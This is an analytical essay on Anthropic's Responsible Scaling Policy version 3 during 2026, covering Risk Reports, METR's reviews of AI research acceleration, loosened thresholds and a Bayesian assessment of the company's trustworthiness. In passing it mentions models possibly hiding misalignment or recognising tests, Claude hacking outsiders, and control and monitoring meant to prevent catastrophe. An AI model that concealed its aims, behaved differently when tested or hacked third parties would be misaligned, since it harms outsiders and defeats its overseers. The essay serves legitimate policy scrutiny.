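For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation by keeping its ASL-3 protections. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is widest for automated research. It recommends controls strict enough that even a company's chief executive could not get around the rules on using its models, but it promises a set of projects, including security research, central logs of its AI development and systematic tests of how Claude behaves.

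Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every publicly released model, and any unreleased one that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. Each report has to present Anthropic's evidence, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic then has to keep to the practices it described or report noteworthy departures from them. This rule gives outsiders a written description to compare with later events.

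The August report ran to 186 pages. In it Anthropic revealed an unreleased system called Model 2, more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. It first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and restrictions would help to prevent a catastrophe if the company were wrong. It is least confident about stopping a model that has bad aims in every setting, and considers prevention only "somewhat likely" in that case. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

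Anthropic may remove passages from the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons. It has to disclose each removal and tries to give a brief reason.

The policy requires outside review in two cases. The first is when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, though that review may stay private.

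Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who carry out the review, and their superiors, may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise anything, including the redactions.

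The Frontier Safety Roadmap has looser rules. Anthropic can change the Roadmap's goals, though it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because the company cannot reach it. Anthropic has promised to keep old Roadmaps online, so outsiders could notice if it lowered a goal.

### Which way the later revisions went

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes gave outsiders more power, and others gave the company more discretion.

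| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Measures AI research progress against an estimate of progress without AI's help, instead of the pace of 2018 to 2024 | Harder for outsiders to check |
| 3.2 | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | The threshold for new weapons requires less damage but more ability | Mixed |
| 3.4 | The AI research threshold adds a second comparison, and further acceleration must be likely | Looser, because the threshold is harder to cross |
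| 3.4 | At least 200 employees get the full Risk Report, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Looser |
| 3.4 | A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose redactions | Stricter on paper, but it already did so |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold for new weapons at models that could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, cause far more damage than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must now be able to replace a specialist whose skills perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have, from designing the weapon to using it.

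Under version 3.1, models would cross the AI research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They would also cross it if AI progress reached twice the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, provided that automation was a plausible cause.

In version 3.4, Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the best pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It wanted to exclude the case where progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI only kept it level. AI would then have doubled the pace, but progress would not be speeding up. The distinction is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes AI research faster and faster. But it also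 means AI could account for half the pace of progress without the company counting the threshold as crossed.

### What outsiders expected

Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard but changed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong requirements and could relax them if rivals did less, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. They also worried that admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report would attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They suggested easy ways to make the policy firmer, such as setting minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models.

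If a model reached a certain ability, the old policy was supposed to stop work until the safeguards were ready. Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, was concerned about losing this tripwire. Without it, danger could grow gradually, with no moment when everyone had to take notice.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic need only convince itself. The same executives decide whether an argument is strong, whether the company has crossed a threshold and whether to go ahead. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, he complained that Anthropic had conceded versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions. He also noted that the trust had not used its new power to demand a review of the August report, and thought it should do so next time.

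### The Roadmap's goals

Anthropic met two fairly easy goals by April. On 6 October, ahead of a January 2027 target, it completed a harder one on automated red-teaming, which means using AI to look for ways past its own safeguards. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it wants its internal red-teaming to find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. That is a demanding standard, because those participants are paid when they succeed.

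Finishing about three months early is some evidence that public goals still motivate people at the company. It is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because Anthropic runs the bounty programmes, does the red-teaming and grades the result. Anthropic also chooses goals it expects to reach, so if it regularly finished early, outsiders would have reason to think the goals were too easy.

### Eleven months without the filters

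The most serious error to come out under version 3 involved safeguards Anthropic had promised to keep. In its August report, the company disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Anthropic had not noticed this earlier. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on ai.rud.is by a writer interested in cybersecurity, the company went back and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". It also raised the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it, because models now did so well on its best tests that the tests were no longer informative.

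Williams and Freund were right about what the policy promised, but the gap shows that a safeguard Anthropic has promised to maintain may not be working everywhere. Anthropic could argue that contractors were trusted users, for whom version 2.0 had allowed access controls and monitoring instead of the full safeguards. But the company changed its rating, so it evidently did not think that argument was enough.

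This is the best example so far of a Risk Report working as intended. Anthropic had to review what it had told the public in February, and it published a correction that made the company look worse. The example also shows the weakness of relying on Anthropic's own account. Readers of the February report could not have known that the filters were off, because Anthropic didn't know either.

### METR's reviews of the February reports

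METR reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, on varying terms. Anthropic arranged these reviews, but version 3 does not seem to have required them, because the company had not classed any of the models as highly capable.

The first concerned the separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. It thought the original mostly presented its evidence clearly.

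The next review was much more critical. In February Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) did not think the company's evidence adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answers too coarse and the wording problematic, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could fully automate it.

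METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests had found no sign that Opus 4.6 could do research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it was automating one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument for it was poor. That supports Mowshowitz's objection, since the company had accepted an argument that an independent reader found inadequate. Outsiders had little chance of noticing this by themselves because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including the survey, internal research tests and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence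 only because it was working with Anthropic on other projects.

METR's review exposed errors in the public report and probably improved it, since METR expected Anthropic to make corrections. But the review appeared in May, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months.

### How the August report described the acceleration

METR later reviewed two parts of the August report. The first review, of the section about misalignment, was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed anything from it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a veto gives Anthropic much more control than the policy would allow in a compulsory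 review, and outsiders would never learn about a review that the company had suppressed.

METR had far better access when it examined the section on automated research. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

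Anthropic's public wording reflected what the company thought most likely, and it was not false. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report applied to. But a reader of the public version would have assumed that the company was comfortably below the threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for Risk Reports that are "direct, candid, and informative", and this passage was not very informative about the most important number.

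The passage looks worse because Anthropic made the AI research threshold harder to cross on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the earlier wording would have led to a different conclusion. This revision is weaker evidence of bad faith than the May 2025 change to the security standard, because crossing the AI research threshold would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing anything.

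### Why a doubling is a late warning

Doubling the rate of AI progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. If computing power grows only at its usual rate, all of the extra progress has to come from better algorithms, as Stein-Perlman had shown for the 2024 threshold. In version 3.4's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.

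Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, makes a rough estimate in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She assumes that algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast, and uses a simple model in which researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally. In that model, quadrupling the work only doubles the rate of discovery, so researchers need to get about four to nine times as much done.

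She then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and for faster progress using up the easy ones sooner. Her estimate is then perhaps tenfold, though she calls it very uncertain. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

If she is even roughly right, Anthropic has chosen a threshold that a company reaches only after AI has transformed its research. The old AI R&D-4 threshold, for a model that could do a junior researcher's job, would have given an earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it has not done so. This strongly supports Painter's concern, because much can change before the policy requires the company to react.

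### METR's finding of 5 November

METR published its wider investigation on the same day as its review of the August section. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

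Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized the 2025 security change, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their conclusions are more persuasive because they changed their minds after seeing the data.

Outsiders would have struggled to reach the same conclusion. The public part of METR's case uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump at the first Mythos model, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

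METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

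Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details would speed up rivals. That is a good reason if true, but Anthropic could also use it to hide anything embarrassing, and only METR can tell whether it did. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have preferred fewer redactions. He wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

Scripps News ran an Associated Press story about the finding the same day, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The coverage partly answers Williams and Freund's worry that transparency would attract little attention, but the news came from an independent organisation, three months after Anthropic had told the public that the factor was below two.

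Cotra read METR's findings beside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### The decision of 10 November

Anthropic announced its decision about the AI research threshold in a securities filing while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

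The day before, Anthropic had published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it was not certain. The two statements are compatible because, since version 3.1, the company has counted the threshold as met if it either observes or expects a doubling of progress, so it does not have to wait for a particular model to qualify. This rule is sensible because by the time tests confirm the doubling, the research behind it is already finished.

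It is also difficult to check because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR could not describe Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

METR's work may have influenced the decision, since Anthropic could review METR's report for redactions before publication. But Anthropic was already warning investors about the threshold on 2 November, and it had the same data as METR. Securities law may also have influenced the decision, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. The policy set the threshold, but it may not be why the public heard about it when it did.

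Karnofsky had argued that removing the pause would make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model was dangerous, and this decision is good evidence for his view. Under version 3, Anthropic declared that AI was about to double the pace of progress, without waiting for proof and nine days before a record share sale. Under version 2.2, that declaration could have obliged the company to stop until it had defences against state hackers, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic making it so close to the sale.

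aysja had replied that the admission would no longer have consequences, and so far she is right too. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

### What meeting the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the projects in its own column of the table. It had completed a version of one of them, the red-teaming, a month earlier. It had also launched its ambitious security projects, but the policy calls for completing them. The central logs are especially important because Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work. No deadline in the plan depends on the threshold.

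The rule on outside review should apply as well, but the wording leaves room for doubt. In the table setting out its plan for this threshold, Anthropic promises Risk Reports "subject to external review". According to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy. The detailed rule applies to a report about a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has decided that its future progress meets the threshold, but says that its newest released model probably does not. It could therefore argue that no model has crossed the threshold yet and that review is not compulsory. The trust could settle the matter by asking for a review.

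The promise to delay raises a similar question. It can apply when Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and the decision may have met that condition. But Anthropic would also have to be clearly ahead or have only careful competitors, and it has not announced that either is true.

So the decision did not require Anthropic to slow down, and the company had no plan to do so alone. In the original prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and says it would lose to its rivals without it. The threshold is meant to warn of that same process. Anthropic can pursue recursive self-improvement and still want to be warned when it arrives, but investors who bought shares because of that plan would not expect the company to stop when the warning came.

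### Errors exposed, decisions unchanged

Version 3 has helped to expose errors. Anthropic itself discovered that the filters were missing and disclosed this in a Risk Report, while METR found the miscounted survey answer and the misleading description of the acceleration. The policy deserves more credit for exposing the missing filters than the other two errors, because it requires Anthropic to report departures from its safeguards, whereas METR's access depended on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate.

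There is no public sign that a Risk Report or a review has led Anthropic to delay a model or give up a line of research. Timing is one reason, since Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report with each new model, and METR's reviews of the August report came out more than two months after it, a long time at a company that was doubling its pace. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. That requirement would constrain the company more than most of the changes it made between April and July.

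Mowshowitz is therefore right that Anthropic usually has to convince only itself before it goes ahead. If it relies heavily on the risk from rivals, the board and the trust must also agree. But his objection is too strong, because others may now judge Anthropic's reasoning afterwards.

The next regular Risk Report is due by the middle of February 2027. Anthropic has to discuss in it whether it has crossed its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends to the whole industry. For automated research, that would mean saying whether it could stop the most capable governments from obtaining its models.

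## How strongly the revisions bear on Anthropic's trustworthiness

Trustworthy and untrustworthy companies both sometimes loosen safety promises. A revision is therefore evidence against Anthropic's trustworthiness only to the extent that an untrustworthy company would have been more likely to make it than a trustworthy one. If both would probably have made the same change, outsiders learn little about the company from it, even if the new version is worse.

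### Samin's two worlds

In November 2025, Mikhail Samin asked Anthropic's employees to reason this way, as part of a long case against trusting the company's leaders. He described two possible worlds. In one, the leaders care more about winning the AI race than about preventing a catastrophe, but have to hide this because their staff care about preventing one. In the other, the company is truthful with its employees. He asked how likely Anthropic's record would be in each world, and whether the evidence consistently favored one of them.

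He had in mind much more than the RSP and the older dispute over advancing the frontier. He accused Anthropic of weakening SB 1047, the California bill on liability, and of trying to kill it, and he said the company behaved better than its rivals only because its own staff objected. One commenter called the first charge complicated and the other two false. The commenter thought the original bill was strong but could not become law, and that Anthropic had wanted to weaken it so that it could.

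Samin's charge about severance agreements is better documented. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Habryka made the practice public in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company was removing such terms and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, answered that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden mentioning it.

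Samin wanted employees to consider all of this together, because someone who has heard a good explanation for each incident may never ask how likely it is that so many would need explaining. That is a sound point, but Samin had collected the incidents that looked bad, and any company that makes thousands of decisions will make some that look bad. A fair test would also include decisions that are hard to explain if he is right.

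Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, advised people to treat Samin's case as a collection of links and mostly ignore its narrative. He objected that "untrustworthy" means little unless a critic says what Anthropic is being compared with, such as other AI companies or companies in general. He also wanted Samin to consider how often Anthropic's leaders had simply changed their minds. Samin replied that a simple description can fit a system with many parts.

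Another commenter thought it extremely implausible that the leaders were working together to deceive their staff, because the company is full of the sort of people who quit OpenAI in protest. The commenter thought it more likely that the leaders mean well but sometimes harm their own mission, perhaps because they hold biased beliefs, describe events in self-serving ways that don't feel like deception to them, or lose track of things. Samin agreed that this was closer to his view than a simple choice between a faithful company and a deceitful one.

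### A worked example

Suppose someone puts the odds at 2 to 1, or 67%, that Anthropic revises its policy in good faith, that is, to manage risk better and not just to suit its business. Anthropic then loosens a security requirement eight days before releasing the first model the requirement would cover, as it did in May 2025. The person guesses that a company acting in good faith would do this with probability 0.2, and a company not acting in good faith with probability 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either kind of company does this.

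Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

odds of good faith = 2 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 0.67

Odds of 0.67 to 1 equal a probability of 40%. But Anthropic also published a redline showing the change. If a company acting in good faith would do that with probability 0.8 and any other company with probability 0.4, the odds double to 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57%.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

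| Assumption | At the start | After the loosening | After the redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 67% | 40% | 57% |
| Starting odds are 4 to 1 | 80% | 57% | 73% |
| Starting odds are even | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| A good-faith company would loosen with probability 0.4 | 67% | 57% | 73% |
| A good-faith company would loosen with probability 0.05 | 67% | 14% | 25% |
| Any other company would publish the redline with probability 0.7 | 67% | 40% | 43% |

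The probability that a good-faith company would loosen the requirement matters most, and it depends on facts that Anthropic has not published. If Anthropic's leaders had always read the old standard leniently, 0.4 is a reasonable estimate and the change is weak evidence about their trustworthiness. If they put off the decision about Claude Opus 4 until the standard was weaker, even 0.05 may be too high.

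The redline is probably weaker evidence of good faith than it is in the example. Anthropic had replaced one footnote in a public document, and critics could have compared the two versions, so even a cynical company had little to gain by hiding the change. Anthropic also published no redline for the much larger rewrites. The probability that a cynical company would publish the redline seems closer to 0.7 than to 0.4, which puts the probability of good faith at 43%.

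"Good faith" also covers both a company that is sincere and disciplined and one that is sincere but talks itself into convenient changes. Suppose the original 67% is split equally between the two, and the second would loosen the requirement as readily as an insincere company, with probability 0.6. After the loosening, the chance that Anthropic is sincere and disciplined falls from 33% to 14%, but the chance that it is sincere at all falls only from 67% to 57%. On these numbers, someone could reasonably lose most of their confidence that Anthropic will hold to a rule and still think its leaders probably mean what they say.

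### When loosenings share a cause

Critics usually cite several loosenings. If three of them each had a probability of 0.2 given good faith and 0.6 otherwise, multiplying these probabilities would lower the probability of good faith from 67% to 7%. But the multiplication is valid only if, whether or not the company is acting in good faith, one loosening doesn't make another more likely.

Some of Anthropic's revisions clearly do not meet that condition. According to Karnofsky, the old policy required security that the company could not build in time. That mistake would explain both the narrower rule on insiders in May 2025 and the end of the pause commitment in February 2026. A company that made the first change for this reason would probably make the second too, whatever its motives.

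Suppose that after the first loosening, a company acting in good faith would make each further, related loosening with probability 0.7, and a company not acting in good faith would do so with probability 0.8. The second loosening then lowers the probability that Anthropic is acting in good faith from 40% to 37%, and a third lowers it to 34%. If the loosenings were independent, the probability would fall to 18% after the second and 7% after the third.

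An unrealistic security target doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its threshold for cyberattacks in 2024 or doubled the interval between tests, so those changes should count as separate evidence. Changes that made the policy stricter, such as the trust's new power to demand outside reviews, should count too.

### Would other developers pass the same test?

Anthropic's two closest rivals have also said that their safety measures may depend on what other developers do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk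 in its April revision, whereas Google DeepMind added a threshold for a similar danger, harmful manipulation, in September 2025.

OpenAI began another revision in August 2026, when its next model, Astra, was approaching a threshold. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards. One was a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

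Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and would need stronger safeguards for release. But not all of OpenAI's conduct was reassuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

These cases make the timing of Anthropic's revisions look less unusual. Companies tend to rewrite a rule shortly before it would apply to a new model, so the direction of the change is better evidence of trustworthiness than its date. OpenAI's announced changes in August 2026 added protections, while Anthropic's in May 2025 narrowed its security requirement to exclude a group of potential thieves. The competitor clauses hurt Anthropic's image more than they cast doubt on its honesty. They suggest that in 2024 and 2025 it responded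 to competition much as its rivals did, although it had asked people to expect more of it.

A company that promises more does face a harder test in one respect, because it has more promises to loosen. For example, if a good-faith company has a 5% chance of having to loosen any given commitment, it has a 64% chance of loosening at least one if it has made 20 specific commitments, but only a 19% chance if it has made four. For a bad-faith company with a 15% chance per commitment, the figures are 96% and 48%. The bad-faith company is therefore 1.5 times as likely as the good-faith one to loosen something when each has made 20 commitments, and 2.6 times as likely when each has made four. So learning that a developer has loosened a commitment should change an outsider's view of it less if it made 20 than if it made four.

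It would be fairer to compare what share of its promises each company has loosened, and how much those promises mattered. Anthropic looks better when judged by share, because it had written down more promises than its rivals, as Stelling and colleagues found. Taking importance into account helps it much less, because it loosened its most important promise, which was to pause.

### Amodei's answer to Calvin

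Anthropic's best defence against being judged untrustworthy for its revisions is conduct that required sacrifice. Amodei made this defence on 21 October 2026 in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through both men's lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Calvin named nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. Four concerned its growth: designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two more were that version 3 of the RSP abandoned the unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and that the separate Frontier Compliance Framework had no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

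The other three concerned how Anthropic dealt with the public and the government. It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that claim. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". And it had circulated a draft bill that would override parts of state law.

Amodei called the first four ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He defended the changes to the RSP and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, so he did not count the revisions among the mistakes he took responsibility for.

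He then gave his own list of nine decisions, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's. By his account, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it let only a few cyber-defence partners use them. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He also wrote that biologists joke about how strict the biological filters are, and that competitors use the filters as a selling point against Claude.

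Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company. He also listed Anthropic's support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The dispute with the Pentagon may have been riskier than any of these. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

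Conduct of this kind can be strong evidence. In the worked example, a single act three times as likely from a good-faith company as from a bad-faith one would fully offset the evidence from the loosening. But the cost of an act doesn't by itself establish how much more likely a good-faith company was to do it. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were expensive and sees no scheme behind them, yet he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did, not always in ways the public could see.

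By Amodei's own account, even a selfish company also has some reason to behave well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. If good conduct attracts staff, that partly offsets what the company gives up. The decisions on his list may share this cause, just as the loosenings share one, so they can't be assumed to be nine independent pieces of evidence of virtue. The Pentagon dispute is the hardest to explain this way, because the government could do the company far more harm than a few extra recruits could repair.

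The Mythos delay is good evidence about Anthropic's leaders but poor evidence for the RSP. The policy had set no threshold for cyberattacks since 2024, and the company gave up its general promise to pause in the same month it began holding Mythos back. Its most expensive known act of restraint therefore seems to have come from its leaders' judgment, which supports the view that the leaders mattered more than the policy's text.

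### The leaked bill

The exchange had started over Calvin's last item, a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how the bill would work. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

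*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language, and that its damage thresholds came from California law. He promised to revise the wording on state powers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that this reply missed the main problem. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone.

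Anthropic's confidential draft bill is useful evidence because the company did not write it to impress the public. The draft weakens the argument from SB 53, since a company can support a modest state law and still prefer a federal one that limits what states do next. But negotiators often start from what they think can pass, and Anthropic agreed to change the text within days. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company known for promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive, so the quick change may also have been damage control.

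### What follows for each kind of trust

The revisions are weak evidence about Anthropic's honesty. The company published every version and announced that it was ending several commitments, but it left important changes out of its notes, including the end of its promise to plan its finances for a pause. Either deception or disorganisation could explain those omissions. The secret severance terms are stronger evidence against Anthropic, because someone has to write a secrecy clause on purpose. But Anthropic also volunteered that its biological filters had been off for contractors, which a company concerned only with its image would have had good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders have reason to check Anthropic's summaries against the documents, but not to assume that it is lying.

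The revisions are much stronger evidence about **reliability**, because the motive matters less. Anthropic's good reasons for dropping its last difficult promise give little assurance that it will keep the next one. A shared cause behind the revisions doesn't weaken this evidence much either, because if Anthropic tends to set targets that look feasible at first and impossible later, its next promises may have the same fault.

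Anthropic has kept some commitments that take money and effort. It built the ASL-3 safeguards, and Amodei writes that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, after committing to this on its own. But it has rewritten other promises, including the ones that might have stopped it from training better models.

What people conclude about Anthropic's judgment depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. One commenter on Samin's case said that compromises that seem sensible to someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely are unacceptable to someone who expects one. Another thought it was probably good that Anthropic had advanced the frontier, but feared that its leaders, who worried much less about misaligned AI than the commenter did, would go ahead on ambiguous evidence. The commenter added that this had "nothing to do with whether they're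 honest".

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The weight of that statement depends on what would convince him, and the revisions give little indication of this. They do show that Anthropic set some of its early targets badly, as even its defenders accept, and took more than two years to replace them.

The revisions alone are weak evidence of whether Anthropic can resist commercial pressure, because each major loosening suited both its business and its leaders' stated view of what was sensible. The Mythos delay and the Pentagon dispute are better evidence, and they favour the company. In both cases, though, Anthropic gave up sales or part of a lead but could keep developing stronger models. The pressure to keep developing is probably harder to resist. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,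 group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company's progress had doubled in speed alongside Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's acceleration doesn't contradict those calls, because he wants governments and companies to slow down together. But Anthropic has yet to show that it would let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety.
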